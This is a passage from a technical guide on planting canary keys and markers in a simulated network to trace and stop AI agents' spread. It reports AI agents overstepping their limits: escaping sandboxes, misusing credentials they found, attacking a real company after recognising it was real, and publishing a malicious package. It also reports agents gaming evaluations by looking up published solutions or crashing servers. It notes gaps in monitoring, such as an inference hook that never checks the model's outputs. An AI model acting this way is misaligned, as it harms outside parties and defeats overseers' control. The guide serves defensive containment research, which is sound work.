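The range should first run without any AI agent for as long as a real experiment would last, so that a weekly backup or scan can set off a marker. The researcher can then give an agent the same tools and starting account as the agents under study and assign it a job such as repairing a failed backup.

In one of Ghifiardi's runs, a legitimate agent caused a false alarm. It had the correct key in its instructions, but it still opened the debugging page and used the canary key it found there instead. In two other runs, one legitimate agent saw the canary key but didn't use it, and another ran out of time. Three runs are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that legitimate agents can use markers too.

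The false-alarm rate probably depends heavily on the model, so a test with one model is a poor guide to another. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that the four newest models in Anthropic's Siren evaluation misused what they found outside their sandboxes in 0.6 to 1.6% of scenarios, compared with 12.7% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. In a typical case, the agent read a credential and ran a command with it, convinced that its task allowed this. Anthropic designed the scenarios to be tempting, and some tasks could not be finished inside the sandbox, so ordinary work should produce fewer false alarms.

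Tracebit sells decoy cloud secrets that raise an alert as soon as anyone reads them. It warns that coding agents on engineers' laptops read everything they can reach, including canaries. Companies can use its product to teach their approved agents to avoid the canaries. This would be a bad idea in a range, because an agent that knows where the canaries are could tell the agents under study.

If the harmless agent keeps using the same marker, the researcher can move that marker away from the task. Some false alarms may remain, and the researcher should publish their rate with the results. False alarms are most misleading in ranges where language models play the employees, because each one could look like another step in the propagation path.

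### The same range without markers

Markers can alter the spread they are meant to trace. An agent that tries a canary key gets an error, and it may spend ten minutes investigating or move on to a different machine. To measure this effect, the researcher runs the same agents in an otherwise identical range without markers and uses ground truth to compare how they spread in each. Both ranges need the same number of working credentials, or the comparison will also measure the effect of having fewer ways in.

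Tracebit has measured large distortions, although it used decoys designed to cause them. It calls these decoys "context bombs", and they disrupt an attacking agent by, for example, triggering the model's safety refusals or sending the agent after a false lead. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* describes tests of the ARTEX attack framework with several models. The agents reached an objective in 58 of 60 runs without decoys, and in 11 of 59 with nine kinds of context bomb in place.

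Ordinary canaries seem to interfere much less. In Tracebit's October 2026 study, the baseline environment already contained standard canaries, and agents still reached at least one objective in 70 of 71 runs. But the canaries may still have changed the agents' routes. An agent that fails to log in to the file server might reach the same data through the mail server, which would not change the number of objectives it reached.

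An agent can also slow down without succeeding less often. One context bomb in the October study is encrypted material that draws the agent into real code-breaking. The model GLM reached an objective in all 10 runs with this material and all 10 without it, but its average time to the first objective was 31.2 minutes with the material and 4.0 minutes without it. Researchers should therefore compare the time of each move and the order in which agents take over machines, as well as the number of machines taken over.

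The two versions of the range should differ only in what the researcher wants to test. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) compared an account without decoys with one that had a single decoy secret containing text meant to trigger a refusal. Agents gained administrator access in 57% of runs without the decoy and 5% of runs with it. The text probably caused the difference, but the design can't separate its effect from the decoy's. A third version, with a decoy secret but no such text, would have done so.

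If ordinary markers change how the agent spreads, the researcher can use fewer of them or replace some with scoped credentials issued to a single machine, which don't block the agent's route.

### Repeated runs and Tracebit's benchmark

Tracebit's November 2026 account of its range describes a procedure worth copying for the main runs. Each run starts in an environment with no trace of earlier runs. Tracebit tests every model in one environment with the decoys and in a control without the new technique, using the same prompt, provider and time limit for both. A run ends when the agent compromises the environment, gives up or runs out of time. Tracebit does 10 runs for each model and technique, and can run 120 environments at once, each with around 300 resources such as user roles, storage and secrets.

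The 951 runs mentioned earlier come from Tracebit's largest published test, a June 2026 benchmark in which ten models had limited access to a simulated company cloud built on Amazon's real one. Brucato (2026), in *Webinar*, reports that agents took 14 minutes on average to gain administrator access. In the runs where they gained it, a canary alert preceded the first critical action 95.9% of the time, by a median of 8 minutes. Half of the first alerts came within two minutes of the start.

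The benchmark had four conditions, and in some of them Tracebit warned the agents that there might be decoys. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes the benchmark as a replication of Tularosa, an experiment in which human attackers worked with or without decoys and with or without a warning.

Tracebit sells the canaries it tested. It openly acknowledged its stake in the result, writing that AI agents that carry out attacks represent "an existential threat to a company like Tracebit". The number of runs makes the result hard to dismiss, but a replication by a group that doesn't sell canaries would be more convincing.

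Rates may also be lower in other ranges. The 95.9% leaves out runs in which the agent never gained administrator access, and agents that search widely are probably more likely both to succeed and to touch a decoy. In its July study, Tracebit told agents to explore the whole environment. An agent with a narrower goal may touch much less, like the one in Ghifiardi's first study that ignored every decoy. Some of Tracebit's canaries trigger when read, so a researcher whose markers trigger only when used should expect fewer alerts.

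Tracebit's measure counts a single early alert as a success, which is the more serious limitation for tracing. If an agent makes five moves and sets off a canary only on the first, the run counts as detected even though the markers missed the other four.

A researcher should therefore score each move separately. Suppose ground truth shows 60 moves across ten runs, and marker alerts identify the source of 21 of them. The markers traced 35% of the moves, even if every run produced an alert in its first two minutes.

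Combined figures can also hide differences between models. In Tracebit's ARTEX tests, agents touched a canary in all 59 runs with decoys. The median time to the first touch was 1 minute 31 seconds with GPT-5.6 Cyber and 12 minutes 36 seconds with GPT-6 Astra. Someone who had tested only GPT-5.6 Cyber would expect alerts from GPT-6 Astra far too early.

### What went wrong in Tracebit's range

Tracebit also reports three problems it ran into while building the range. Agents noticed that its imitation of Amazon's cloud was fake, found footholds that earlier agents had left, and completed attacks that the scoring software didn't recognise.

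Tracebit says from experience that tests on a local setup or a single bare cloud account produce bad data. It now builds its environments in Amazon's real cloud, with roles, documents, backups and working code that fit one fictional company. A range cut off from the internet has to imitate the cloud, but the researcher can still make the fictional company coherent and search the transcripts for remarks that a service looks simulated. If the agents that make these remarks spread differently from the rest, the researcher should report the two groups separately.

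A foothold left over from an earlier run can make an agent's path impossible to trace. For example, an agent in run 11 might create an administrator account on the file server. If the account is still there in run 12, the next agent can log in with it and skip every marker on the way. Deleting whatever the last agent seems to have changed is unreliable, so the researcher should rebuild the range from a clean original before each run and compare its accounts, keys and scheduled jobs with a master list. Anything that several runs share, such as a software store, should be rebuilt and checked in the same way.

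Scoring errors can make markers look better than they are. Suppose the scoring software records a compromise in six of ten runs, and all six produced alerts, so the detection rate appears to be 100%. If a reader of the transcripts then finds two more compromises that produced no alerts, the rate drops to six out of eight, or 75%. The compromises that the software misses are likely to be the ones without alerts, because an agent that takes an unexpected route may avoid both the scoring rules and the markers.

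Scoring software can also mark a run as successful when it shouldn't. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found agents that looked up published solutions to security exercises, and others that crashed a server instead of exploiting the intended weakness. Researchers therefore need to read transcripts of both successful and failed runs.

A language model can help with the reading, but it may agree with whatever the researcher suggests. Tracebit's *AI Agents vs. Canaries* mentions this difficulty in the company's own research. One precaution is to ask the model which machines and accounts the agent controlled without telling it which markers raised alerts. The researcher can then compare its answer with the alerts and check any disagreement by hand.

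### How much ten runs can show

If a marker raises no alerts in ten runs, its true alert rate could still be well above zero. If the true rate were 20%, ten runs in a row would produce no alerts 10.7% of the time (0.8¹⁰).

The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. At the 95% level, it contains every true rate *p* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error for *n* runs is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With no alerts the observed rate is 0, so the upper limit is the value of *p* that satisfies

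*p* = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Squaring both sides and solving gives *p* = 3.842/(*n* + 3.842). For ten runs, *p* is 27.8%. The same formula gives the largest plausible miss rate when every run produces an alert.

| Number of runs | No alerts: true rate could be as high as | Alerts in every run: true rate could be as low as |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43.5% | 56.5% |
| 10 | 27.8% | 72.2% |
| 20 | 16.1% | 83.9% |
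| 50 | 7.1% | 92.9% |
| 100 | 3.7% | 96.3% |

To show that a marker's alert rate is at least 90%, a researcher needs 35 runs without a miss. This is easy when an attack takes 20 minutes but not when it takes a week, as in the Toronto experiment. Even if a marker had raised an alert in all 15 of those runs, the lower limit on its alert rate would have been only about 80%. Ghifiardi's agent used the canary key in 19 of 20 sessions, but the true rate could be anywhere from 76% to 99%.

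The calculation assumes independent runs, so *n* has to be the number of runs, not the number of alerts or moves. Agents in a run share notes and tend to repeat whatever worked, so fifty alerts from ten runs are not fifty independent observations. Combining runs from different models causes a similar problem. If all 59 of Tracebit's ARTEX runs were alike, the lower limit would be 94%, but each model had only nine or ten runs, which supports a lower limit of 70 to 72% for any one model.

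Comparisons need even more runs. Suppose agents take over the file server in 8 of 10 runs without markers and 5 of 10 with them. If the markers made no difference, there would be a 35% chance of a gap at least this large, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. About 40 runs of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 80% to 50%. Ten runs of each kind are enough to detect only very large effects, such as a context bomb that stops almost every attack.

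The researcher should decide which runs to exclude before looking at the alerts. Tracebit leaves out runs that fail for unrelated reasons, such as the model becoming unavailable, and its October study also excludes refusals. These rules are reasonable, but applying them after seeing the alerts can distort the results of a small sample. If 8 of 10 runs produced alerts and the researcher then finds a reason to drop the other two, the alert rate rises from 80% to 100%.

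### When a run produces no alerts

The researcher has to compare the collector's records with ground truth to find out why a particular run was silent, because the number of runs doesn't explain it.

| What ground truth shows | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never got beyond its first machine | It was too weak, or the test setup held it back | Check time limits and failed requests, then try a stronger agent |
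| The agent used a marker, but the collector has no alert | The marker or its reporting is broken | Repeat the scripted test from the same machine |
| The agent spread without coming across a marker | The route had no markers | Add markers along that route |
| The agent read a marker and didn't use it | It had another way forward, or it distrusted the marker | Check which other credentials it tried |

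Weak agents can make markers look ineffective or defences look strong. In one of Ghifiardi's multi-agent runs, none of the five attackers used the canary key. All six agents in the run, including the legitimate one, shared the same local model and averaged about five turns each in their three minutes. In another run, no agent stole any records, but all 90 requests for them went to an address that didn't exist. A safety filter in the test software also blocked 19 of one agent's 40 requests.

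A researcher can learn more from a silent run by planting unique strings that raise no alert but show up in the transcript. Irregular uses this method in FrontierCyber, a benchmark that has models attack real products. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) gives the example of a phone with a uniquely named app. A web browser shouldn't be able to see which apps are installed, so if the name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past the browser's restrictions, even if it gets no further. In a range, a different invented project name on each machine would do the same. If the file server's project name appears in the transcript, the agent has at least read something from that server, and the researcher can look for the route it took.

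## Deciding what happens when a marker is used

An alert can trigger anything from a new line in a log to the end of the experiment, and the researcher should choose the response before the agents start. Stopping an agent early protects people outside the simulated network, but it also cuts short the path the markers are meant to trace.

Agents move too fast for anyone to decide on a response during a run, and people can misjudge a warning even with weeks to think about it. In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and accessing the network without permission. According to CafeF's *Hãng AI phải hoãn ra mắt mô hình AI mới* (2026), the managers who handled incidents didn't recognise what this meant, and OpenAI didn't connect the activity to the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July. About 700 agents had taken part in that attack. With a written rule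 that any unapproved network access ends the run, staff could have acted on the warning without understanding it.

Fixing the rule in advance also protects the results from bias. If a researcher watches the alerts and chooses which runs to stop, the lengths of the recorded paths will partly depend on how cautious that researcher is.

### Record, revoke, pause or end the run

The mildest response is to record the alert and do nothing else. The agent gets the same error it would get for any wrong key and carries on. This lets researchers keep tracing the agent's path but does not stop it from doing harm, so it is acceptable only while everything the agent can reach is simulated.

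Revoking one agent's access makes the range's services refuse its requests while other agents continue. A company would usually want this, but it limits how much of the agent's path can be traced. In the earlier example, each machine held 12 credentials, two of them fake, and an agent that tried four had a 57.6% chance of raising an alert. If that agent follows a path of five machines, chooses credentials independently on each, and loses access at its first alert, it will reach 1.7 machines on average and has a 3% chance of reaching the fifth.

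Revocation may also make an escape more likely, because an agent whose requests all suddenly fail is in much the same position as one with an impossible task. Anthropic warns evaluators that when a target is offline or the task is impossible, agents often look for other ways to complete the challenge, which can take them outside the permitted scope. In Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026), Eric Brandwine, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, similarly says that agents with impossible tasks start trying absurd things, such as breaking out of sandboxes and looking for more keys.

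To pause a run, the researcher suspends every virtual machine from the computer that hosts them. Pausing only the model isn't enough, because programs the agent has started will keep running. The agent that attacked Perplexity installed a program at another company, and Help Net Security reports that this program called back to the attacker about 1,000 times over 15 hours. Pausing makes connections time out, and clocks may be wrong when the machines resume, so it is best kept for cases where the researcher can't interpret the data without inspecting the run.

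Of these responses, only ending the run reliably protects outsiders, and it protects them only from what the agent would have done next.

Some markers, such as Tracebit's context bombs, have a response built in. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gained full administrator access in 93% of runs without a context bomb and in no runs with one. Canary alerts still arrived in every case. That is a good result for a company, but in a tracing experiment a context bomb would often end the path at the machine that held it. Context bombs also can't replace a barrier, because Tracebit had not tested them on models with their safety training removed.

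### A rule for each kind of marker

A sensible default is to record alerts from inside the range and end the run when a boundary marker raises one. The planting record should list the response for each marker, so software can look it up when an alert arrives.

| Event | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent tries a canary credential inside the range | Record | The key opens nothing, and the agent's next move is part of the path |
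| An agent logs in with another machine's scoped credential | Record, and let the login succeed | This is the spread under study |
| Something contacts a planted web address or decoy tool server | Record, and identify the program responsible | Routine software often contacts these |
| A marker from an earlier run raises an alert | Pause | An agent may have survived the reset |
| A decoy service or the collector stops reporting | Pause | Agents may be moving untraced |
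| A boundary marker raises an alert | End the run | The agent or the marker has left the range |

Anthropic has adopted a similar rule for its own evaluations. After the incidents it disclosed in July, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks it from running, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks outside evaluators to end any exercise in which the agent goes beyond its scope.

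Researchers can't leave the agent to decide what happens when a marker is used. Anthropic found that in all four runs where Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company, the model eventually recognised the system as real but didn't stop.

When a boundary marker raises an alert, a script should immediately cut the range's outgoing connections, stop the model and suspend the machines, saving their memory and disks. It should then call a person to find out what the agent did outside the range, because ending the run doesn't undo that. For example, stopping Claude Mythos 5 would not have taken down the malicious package it had published, which PyPI's own security system removed.

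The plan should also name the person who will notify the owners of any real system an agent reaches. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and contacted the affected organisations four days later. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Notification can take much longer. OpenAI told the Australian government about its agent's breach 84 days after it happened, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga.

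A false alarm from a boundary marker loses at most one run, which might be a week's work in an experiment like Toronto's, but this is a small loss compared with an attack on a real company. Discarding the runs that a boundary marker ends would make spread look more limited than it is, because agents that escape are probably among those that spread furthest. Statisticians call such observations "censored", meaning the true value is at least as large as the recorded one. Instead of discarding these runs, the researcher can report the path up to the moment each run ended and state how many ended early.

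### Stopping an agent with an inference hook

In December 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies the security risks of its models, showed how honeytokens can stop agents when combined with inference hooks. These hooks let a customer's server inspect whatever Claude is about to receive. According to Anthropic, Claude waits until the server answers "allow" or "deny".

To use this with markers, the customer gives the server a list of planted strings. If the agent opens a file that contains one, the server finds the string in the tool's result and answers "deny", so the text never reaches the model.

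The hook therefore responds as soon as an agent reads a marker, and in a range this is often too early. In GitGuardian's test, a hook set to deny would have blocked the agent at the first credential it found, although the model never used any of the credentials. For markers inside the range, the researcher should use the hook's shadow mode, which always returns "allow".

Denial is better suited to strings planted outside the range, such as in a file on the computer that hosts the virtual machines. No agent should be able to see that file, so if its string turns up in a tool's result, the agent has got out of the range, and the server can withhold the result before the model sees it. A canary key in the same file would raise an alert only if the agent later tried to use it.

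However, the hook doesn't check the model's answers, so an agent could send a harmful command to a real system without reading a planted string. A separate check on actions can cover some of this gap. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes using Anthropic's Siren evaluation to tune one such check, auto mode, which examines an agent's actions before they run.

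A denial also leaves the agent's other programs running, so when the server finds a boundary string, it should signal the script that ends the run. An agent that has installed its own copy of a model, as in Palisade's tests, can bypass the checkpoint.

Customers can choose how long Claude waits for the server and what happens if no answer comes. If the researcher relies on the hook to stop escapes, a missing answer should count as "deny". Otherwise a crashed server would remove the protection without anyone noticing.

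### Cutting off one agent

Ghifiardi tested a narrower response, in which an alert blocks only one client. The test ran on Google's cloud, with a gateway that controlled access to invented records. Ghifiardi gave the attacking client a valid key, so that only an alert could make the gateway refuse it.

The attacker logged in to a decoy service run with OpenCanary. A small program accepted the decoy's alert only because it came from the decoy's verified address. The program then removed the password from the alert, signed it with a secret created for that run and passed it to the gateway. The gateway, which rejects any alert more than 30 seconds old, accepted this one and blocked the attacker 13 milliseconds after the decoy recorded the login. The attacker's next request for the records failed 76 milliseconds later, even though its key was still valid.

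The whole sequence took at most 303 milliseconds from the start of the login, including the time the test software needed to send and check requests. An earlier version took 266 milliseconds. A legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests after the attacker lost access. Both times are single measurements on one small virtual machine, and Ghifiardi did no load testing, so a busy range might respond more slowly.

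Such a narrow block works only if the gateway can tell clients apart. In this test, the gateway identified clients by the address of their network connection and ignored the part of a request where a client can claim a different address, so the attacker's attempt to fake its address failed. But many clients on a company network can share one address, and blocking it would cut off all of them. An attacker can also change addresses, and the one that targeted Perplexity used about 290.

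In a range, an agent gets a new address by taking over another machine. Ghifiardi's later tests with groups of agents avoided this problem by giving each agent a signed identity. The TechRadar piece also recommends a separate, short-lived and revocable credential for every agent. The proxy that connects the range to the model is a good place to check the credential, because the researcher can then cut off an agent whichever machine it is on. Each copy of an agent needs its own credential, because revoking a shared one would stop every copy that uses it.

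In the most informative of the group tests, three of the five attackers used the canary key and immediately lost access, 39, 54 and 59 seconds after the debugging page had given them the key. Nearly all of that delay came before the agents used the key, since the gateway blocked each one on first use. It then refused 58 more requests from the three, some of them repeating the canary key minutes later, while the other agents kept their access. The records stayed safe, but the blocks can't be credited for that because every request for the records in this run went to the wrong address.

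### When a legitimate agent uses a marker

In another of these group tests, the legitimate agent used the canary key and lost its access too. The defence cut off five of the six agents in that run, including the one it was supposed to protect.

That agent had no legitimate reason to use the marker, because its instructions already contained a key that worked. But it was wrong to infer that anyone who uses a marker must be an intruder. A language model may try a key because it looks useful, without checking whether it needs one. Ghifiardi concludes that defenders should treat the use of a marker as strong but not conclusive evidence of an intruder.

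This kind of false alarm does less harm in tracing than in a company. The alert correctly showed that the key had gone from the debugging page to that agent, and a researcher who knows which agents have instructions to attack can label the event accordingly. But an attacker could also have sent the key to the legitimate agent in a message, which would make the alert part of the path being traced. The researcher should therefore keep these alerts and read the transcripts behind them.

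False alarms become a bigger problem as the number of legitimate agents grows. Suppose language models play 30 employees, and each has a 1.6% chance of using a marker during a run. That was the highest rate of misuse among the four newest models in Siren. The chance of at least one false alarm in a run is

1 − 0.984³⁰ = 38%.

If the range also has one attacker that uses a marker in 95% of runs, about a third of the agents that raise alerts will be legitimate. The share could be lower in ordinary work, which tempts agents less than Siren's scenarios do, or much higher with an older model such as Mythos 5.

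If every alert ended the run, false alerts from employees could end 38% of runs. Ghifiardi used a 15-minute block on one agent, which does much less damage when the alert is false. The block still leaves that employee's work undone, which might change what an attacker finds on the machine, so recording is still better for tracing a path. Short, narrow blocks suit experiments that test the response itself. The threshold can also depend on how conclusive a marker is. In Ghifiardi's first study, one use of the canary key or 12 requests to other decoys ended a session.

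Researchers can also give legitimate agents an alternative to using a key they find. In Siren, according to Clubic, a tool for reporting flaws in the sandbox reduced the share of scenarios in which models reached outside it by 7 to 33 percentage points. The simulated employees could have a similar tool, along with an instruction to stop and ask when a task needs access they don't have. Their instructions must be the same in runs with and without markers.

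### Alert delays and the speed of agents

An alert must arrive quickly for any response to stop an agent in time. Computertrends describes an attack on one of Amazon's decoy servers, which offered tools for obtaining cloud keys and running commands. The attacker used the right tool to steal decoy keys within 348 milliseconds of reading the tools' descriptions. It tested the keys within ten seconds and carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes. Amazon has only moderate confidence that this was an autonomous agent, but a person would have needed hours to understand the unfamiliar tools.

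The attacker averaged 7.4 actions a minute, which gives a rough idea of what each delay would allow:

| How the alert leads to a response | Delay | Actions by then |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy service and automatic block, as in Ghifiardi's test | 0.3 seconds | 0 or 1 |
| A person who reacts within a minute | 1 minute | 7 |
| Amazon's audit log at its fastest | 2 minutes | 15 |
| Amazon's audit log at its slowest | 30 minutes | All 94 |

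At its slowest, Amazon's log would also take up all of the 8-minute median warning that Tracebit measured in its benchmark. A boundary marker made from a real Amazon key therefore has a serious weakness, because the agent could be outside for half an hour before the run ended. The researcher should add a boundary marker that reports immediately, such as a unique web address on a server the researcher controls, and set the range's firewall to raise an alert for any unexpected outgoing connection.

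Averages also understate how much an agent can do in a burst. About a quarter of the actions on Amazon's decoy came less than half a second after the previous one. The longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when the attacker was changing strategy. The agent that attacked Perplexity was much faster. Help Net Security puts its peak at more than 200 requests a second, and its average was about 62 (48,000 requests in 13 minutes). Even at the average rate, about 19 requests would get through in 303 milliseconds.

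Some detectors aim to act before the first request. *Honeypots for AI Agents* points out that Snare is one, and Chauhan and Revankar designed their probe to detect a model accessing a credential before it has written any output. Neither helps if the agent gets out through a software flaw and never touches a credential. A single request can publish a malicious package or delete a stranger's files, so the network itself has to block anything that must not happen even once.

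## Reconstructing the path of spread from marker records

At the end of a run, the collector holds a list of alerts, each with a marker's identifier and the machine that used it. To reconstruct the propagation path, the researcher joins this list to the planting record, puts the alerts in order and draws a step for each one. Comparing the result with ground truth shows how often paths reconstructed from markers are wrong, which is useful to know where markers are the only evidence, such as outside the range.

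### From alerts to steps

Suppose a range has five machines, A to E, with one canary key on each, and an agent starts on A. The collector receives three alerts, and the planting record supplies the third column of this table:

| Time of use | Key | Planted on | Used from | Inferred step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:14 | Key A | A | B | A→B |
| 11:02 | Key B | B | C | B→C |
| 11:47 | Key A | A | D | A→D |

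Before drawing any steps, the researcher removes alerts from scripted tests or from an earlier run's markers, and keeps only the first use of each key from each machine. Using key A on A itself adds no step, but it does show that something on A has read the key.

The step A→B means only that the key got from A to B. The simplest explanation is that an agent read the key on A and then took over B, but for every step the researcher should list the alternatives and the record that would rule each one out. For example, an agent might already have controlled B and read the file on A over the network. Control would then have spread from B to A, opposite to the key, and A's logs would show a connection from B. An agent on another machine might have sent its request through B, which B's network traffic could reveal. Or a backup job on B might have copied the key and tried it, and the process record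 would then identify the job.

The researcher should finish this list before looking at ground truth, because the right explanation will seem obvious to anyone who already knows it. In this example, ground truth shows four steps: A→B, B→C, B→D and C→E. The agent on B had kept A's key in its notes, and after taking over D it tried the key from there. The agent on C took over E through a software flaw and used no marker.

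### Scoring the path and correcting it

Two of the three inferred steps are right (67%), and the reconstruction includes two of the four real steps (50%). A researcher should report both figures, because someone who drew only A→B would score 100% on the first and 25% on the second. Scoring machines separately from steps also helps, because an inferred step can have the right destination but the wrong source, as A→D does. The markers correctly showed that agents had reached B, C and D, and missed only E.

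Random guessing would score almost as well as the markers did here. Suppose a researcher knew only that agents took over B, C and D in that order, and guessed the source of each at random from the machines that agents already controlled. The guess for B would always be right, because agents controlled only A at that point. The guess for C would be right half the time and the guess for D a third of the time, for an average of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83 correct steps. In the Toronto experiment, where agents took over about 23 machines, the same method would get an average of 3.7 steps right, or 16%. Markers can therefore improve on guessing by much more in a large range, and a score from a small range means little without the score for guessing.

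Each error in the example has a log and a marker that could correct it:

| Error | Log that would settle it | Marker that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A→D instead of B→D | Connections into D, which would show that the agent came from B | A scoped credential that only B holds and D accepts, if the agent logs in with it from B |
| C→E missing | An outside check that finds an agent on E, and the traffic from C just before it appeared | A scoped credential that only C holds and E accepts, if the agent logs in instead of using the flaw |

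Planting more canary keys would have helped less. If the agent on D had also tried key B, the researcher would have known that something from B had reached D. But an agent on C also had that key, so the spread to D could have come from either B or C. An alert from a canary key planted on E would have shown that something had read a file there, but not how it got in.

The researcher could also change the rule to draw each step from the machine that last used the key. This gives B→D, which is correct here but would be wrong if an agent had gone straight from A to D. If no log shows which machine the agent came from, the path should show D with a dotted line and list A, B and C as possible sources.

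### The Witty worm

In March 2004, the Witty worm infected more than 12,000 machines in 75 minutes through a flaw in security products from Internet Security Systems. Nobody had planted markers for it, but Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005), in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, worked out much of its spread from network telescopes, which are large blocks of unused internet addresses whose owners record whatever arrives. Each telescope covered 1/256 of all addresses, so most of the worm's packets never reached it.

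The worm chose its targets with a simple random number generator,

*X*ᵢ₊₁ = (214,013 × *X*ᵢ + 2,531,011) mod 2³²,

so anyone who knows one number can calculate all the later ones. Each packet revealed the top half of three consecutive numbers, two of them in the target's address and one in its port number. The hidden half of the first number had 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible values. Kumar and colleagues tried them all, and exactly one was always consistent with the other two numbers. A single packet was therefore enough to recover the state of the generator on the machine that sent it.

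The worm sometimes reseeded its generator with the number of milliseconds since the machine had booted. Any two of these seeds had to differ by the time that had passed between them, which helped the researchers identify the right ones. They could then list every packet an infected machine had sent, including those the telescopes had missed.

To find which machine had infected a new victim, researchers studying a worm looked for one that had sent the victim a packet in the ten seconds before it appeared. They calculated that the chance of two machines hitting the same victim within ten seconds was about 1%, because the worm was sending about 4 million packets a second in total, or 40 million in ten seconds, to more than 4 billion addresses.

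A careful reconstruction can still leave room for a rival explanation. Of 135 infected machines at a US military site, 110 appeared within ten seconds of the worm's release, much too soon for random targeting. Kumar and colleagues concluded that the attacker had started with a list of targets. They also considered whether these machines had caught the worm early because they were monitoring traffic to large blocks of addresses. They rejected this explanation because many of the machines had begun to spread the worm before it had sent any packets to their own block of 65,536 addresses.

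Errata Security (2014) revived the rejected explanation with evidence from the packets' contents. The attacker's program sent 647 bytes, but the worm's packets were at least 768 bytes long. Each of the first victims filled the 121-byte gap with whatever was in its memory, and every later copy contained the same bytes. If the attacker had started with a list of a hundred machines, there should have been about a hundred versions of these bytes. Errata Security found two, and traced 80% of later infections to a single machine in the third generation.

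Errata Security also points out that the army monitored bases across its network with machines that had Fort Huachuca addresses. If so, Kumar and colleagues checked the wrong addresses, because one of these machines could have caught a packet meant for another base. The inherited bytes are better evidence because, like a marker, they record descent directly. But they are prone to the same error as the example above. When a machine happened to send a shorter packet, it cut off the most recent bytes, so some victims appear closer to the start of the outbreak than they were, just as D appears to come from A.

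### Chains of logins

Companies usually have to reconstruct movement from login records. Ho, Dhiman and colleagues (2021), in *Hopper*, did this with 15 months of Dropbox records covering 784 million logins between 2,327 machines. Most were routine events such as print jobs, and filtering left about 3.5 million.

Hopper links two logins if the first arrives at the machine where the second starts and happens no more than 24 hours before it. Dropbox makes users log in again after 24 hours, so an older login could not have led directly to the new one. Hopper then repeats the search backwards from each earlier login. This can produce many possible histories for a single login, only one of which is true.

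Suppose an attacker on Alice's laptop logs in to a server as Alice, steals Bob's password there and uses it to log in to a second server. If Bob has not been on the first server that day, someone else must have used his password, and Hopper labels the path "clear". If Bob has been there, the second login could be his own, and the path is "unclear". For unclear paths, Hopper raises an alert only if the sequence of logins is unusual enough.

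Ho and colleagues tested Hopper on 326 simulated attacks and one by Dropbox's security testers. Hopper detected 309 of the 327, with about nine false alarms a day. More than half of the attacks (180) produced unclear paths. Mistakes in joining logins caused 19% of the false alarms on clear paths and over 49% of those on unclear ones. Many came from gateway machines that several administrators used on the same day.

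A canary password in Bob's name on the first server would remove some of this doubt, because Bob has no reason to use it, whereas he might use a working password even if it existed only there.

Hopper gives each of a login's *N* possible histories a weight of 1/*N* when it compares a new path with past ones. For the step to D, a researcher could likewise give A, B and C a weight of one third each until a log shows which one was the source. The researcher can then score that step as a third of a point instead of zero, without presenting a guess as a finding.

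Hopper's 94.5% detection rate counts any attack in which at least one part raised an alert, so it doesn't measure the share of paths Hopper reconstructed correctly. Ho and colleagues assume that every move leaves a login record, and they exclude malware that spreads by itself. Their method could find B→D if the agent logged in, but it could not find C→E.

### Copied keys and delayed use

The time limits that worked for Witty and Hopper are a problem with AI agents, which may keep a key for days before using it. If D normally receives two logins an hour, the chance that an unrelated login falls within a given ten-second window is about 0.6%, but a 24-hour window will contain 48 unrelated logins on average. A unique key still identifies its source after a week, so markers are most useful when the delay is long.

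Delays can still make the steps appear in the wrong order. In the example, D's alert came at 11:47, but the agent may have taken over D at 10:40 and waited an hour before trying the key. It would then have reached D before C, and could have attacked C from D. An alert therefore gives the latest time an agent could have first reached a machine, and the researcher should search the machine's own records for earlier signs.

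Copied markers can also make the reconstructed path wrong. If an agent saves the key from machine A in a file on machine B and another agent finds it there, the planting record still lists A as the source, although the second agent got the key from B. After the run, the researcher can search every machine's saved disk for copies of each marker and check the file-access logs to see what read them. This will miss copies that an agent deleted or kept only in memory.

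A decoy service can avoid part of the problem by handing out a new key for every request, so that each key belongs to one theft. In a case on longform.social, one machine searched a decoy web server for 1,139 file names in 19 seconds and read a file of planted Amazon keys twice. Between 28 and 48 seconds later, a second machine used the keys with different software. The keys connect the two machines, and if the server had issued new ones for each request, they would also show which of the two reads they came from.

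The attack on Amazon's decoy server that Computertrends describes is a simpler case, because the agent tested the credentials within ten seconds of getting them from the decoy's tool. As Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) also reports, it then opened a second connection over SSH. It set up scheduled tasks so it could return, listed storage and user accounts, requested a key to Amazon's AI service and tried five ways to get the decoy's synthetic data out.

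The planted credentials linked the tool call to the test, even though the two requests went to different services. They also link the call to an SSH login if the agent logs in with something it could only have got from the decoy. Otherwise the link depends on timing and source address, which are weaker evidence on a server that the whole internet can reach. A researcher who builds such a decoy should therefore have the tool return an SSH password along with the cloud key, both unique to that call.

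Under the procedure, this case has one step, from the decoy to wherever the agent tested the credentials. The 94 actions that followed took place around the decoy and its simulated environment. They show a lot about what the agent was trying to do but very little about how it would have spread through a network.

### Several agents, shared notes and clocks that disagree

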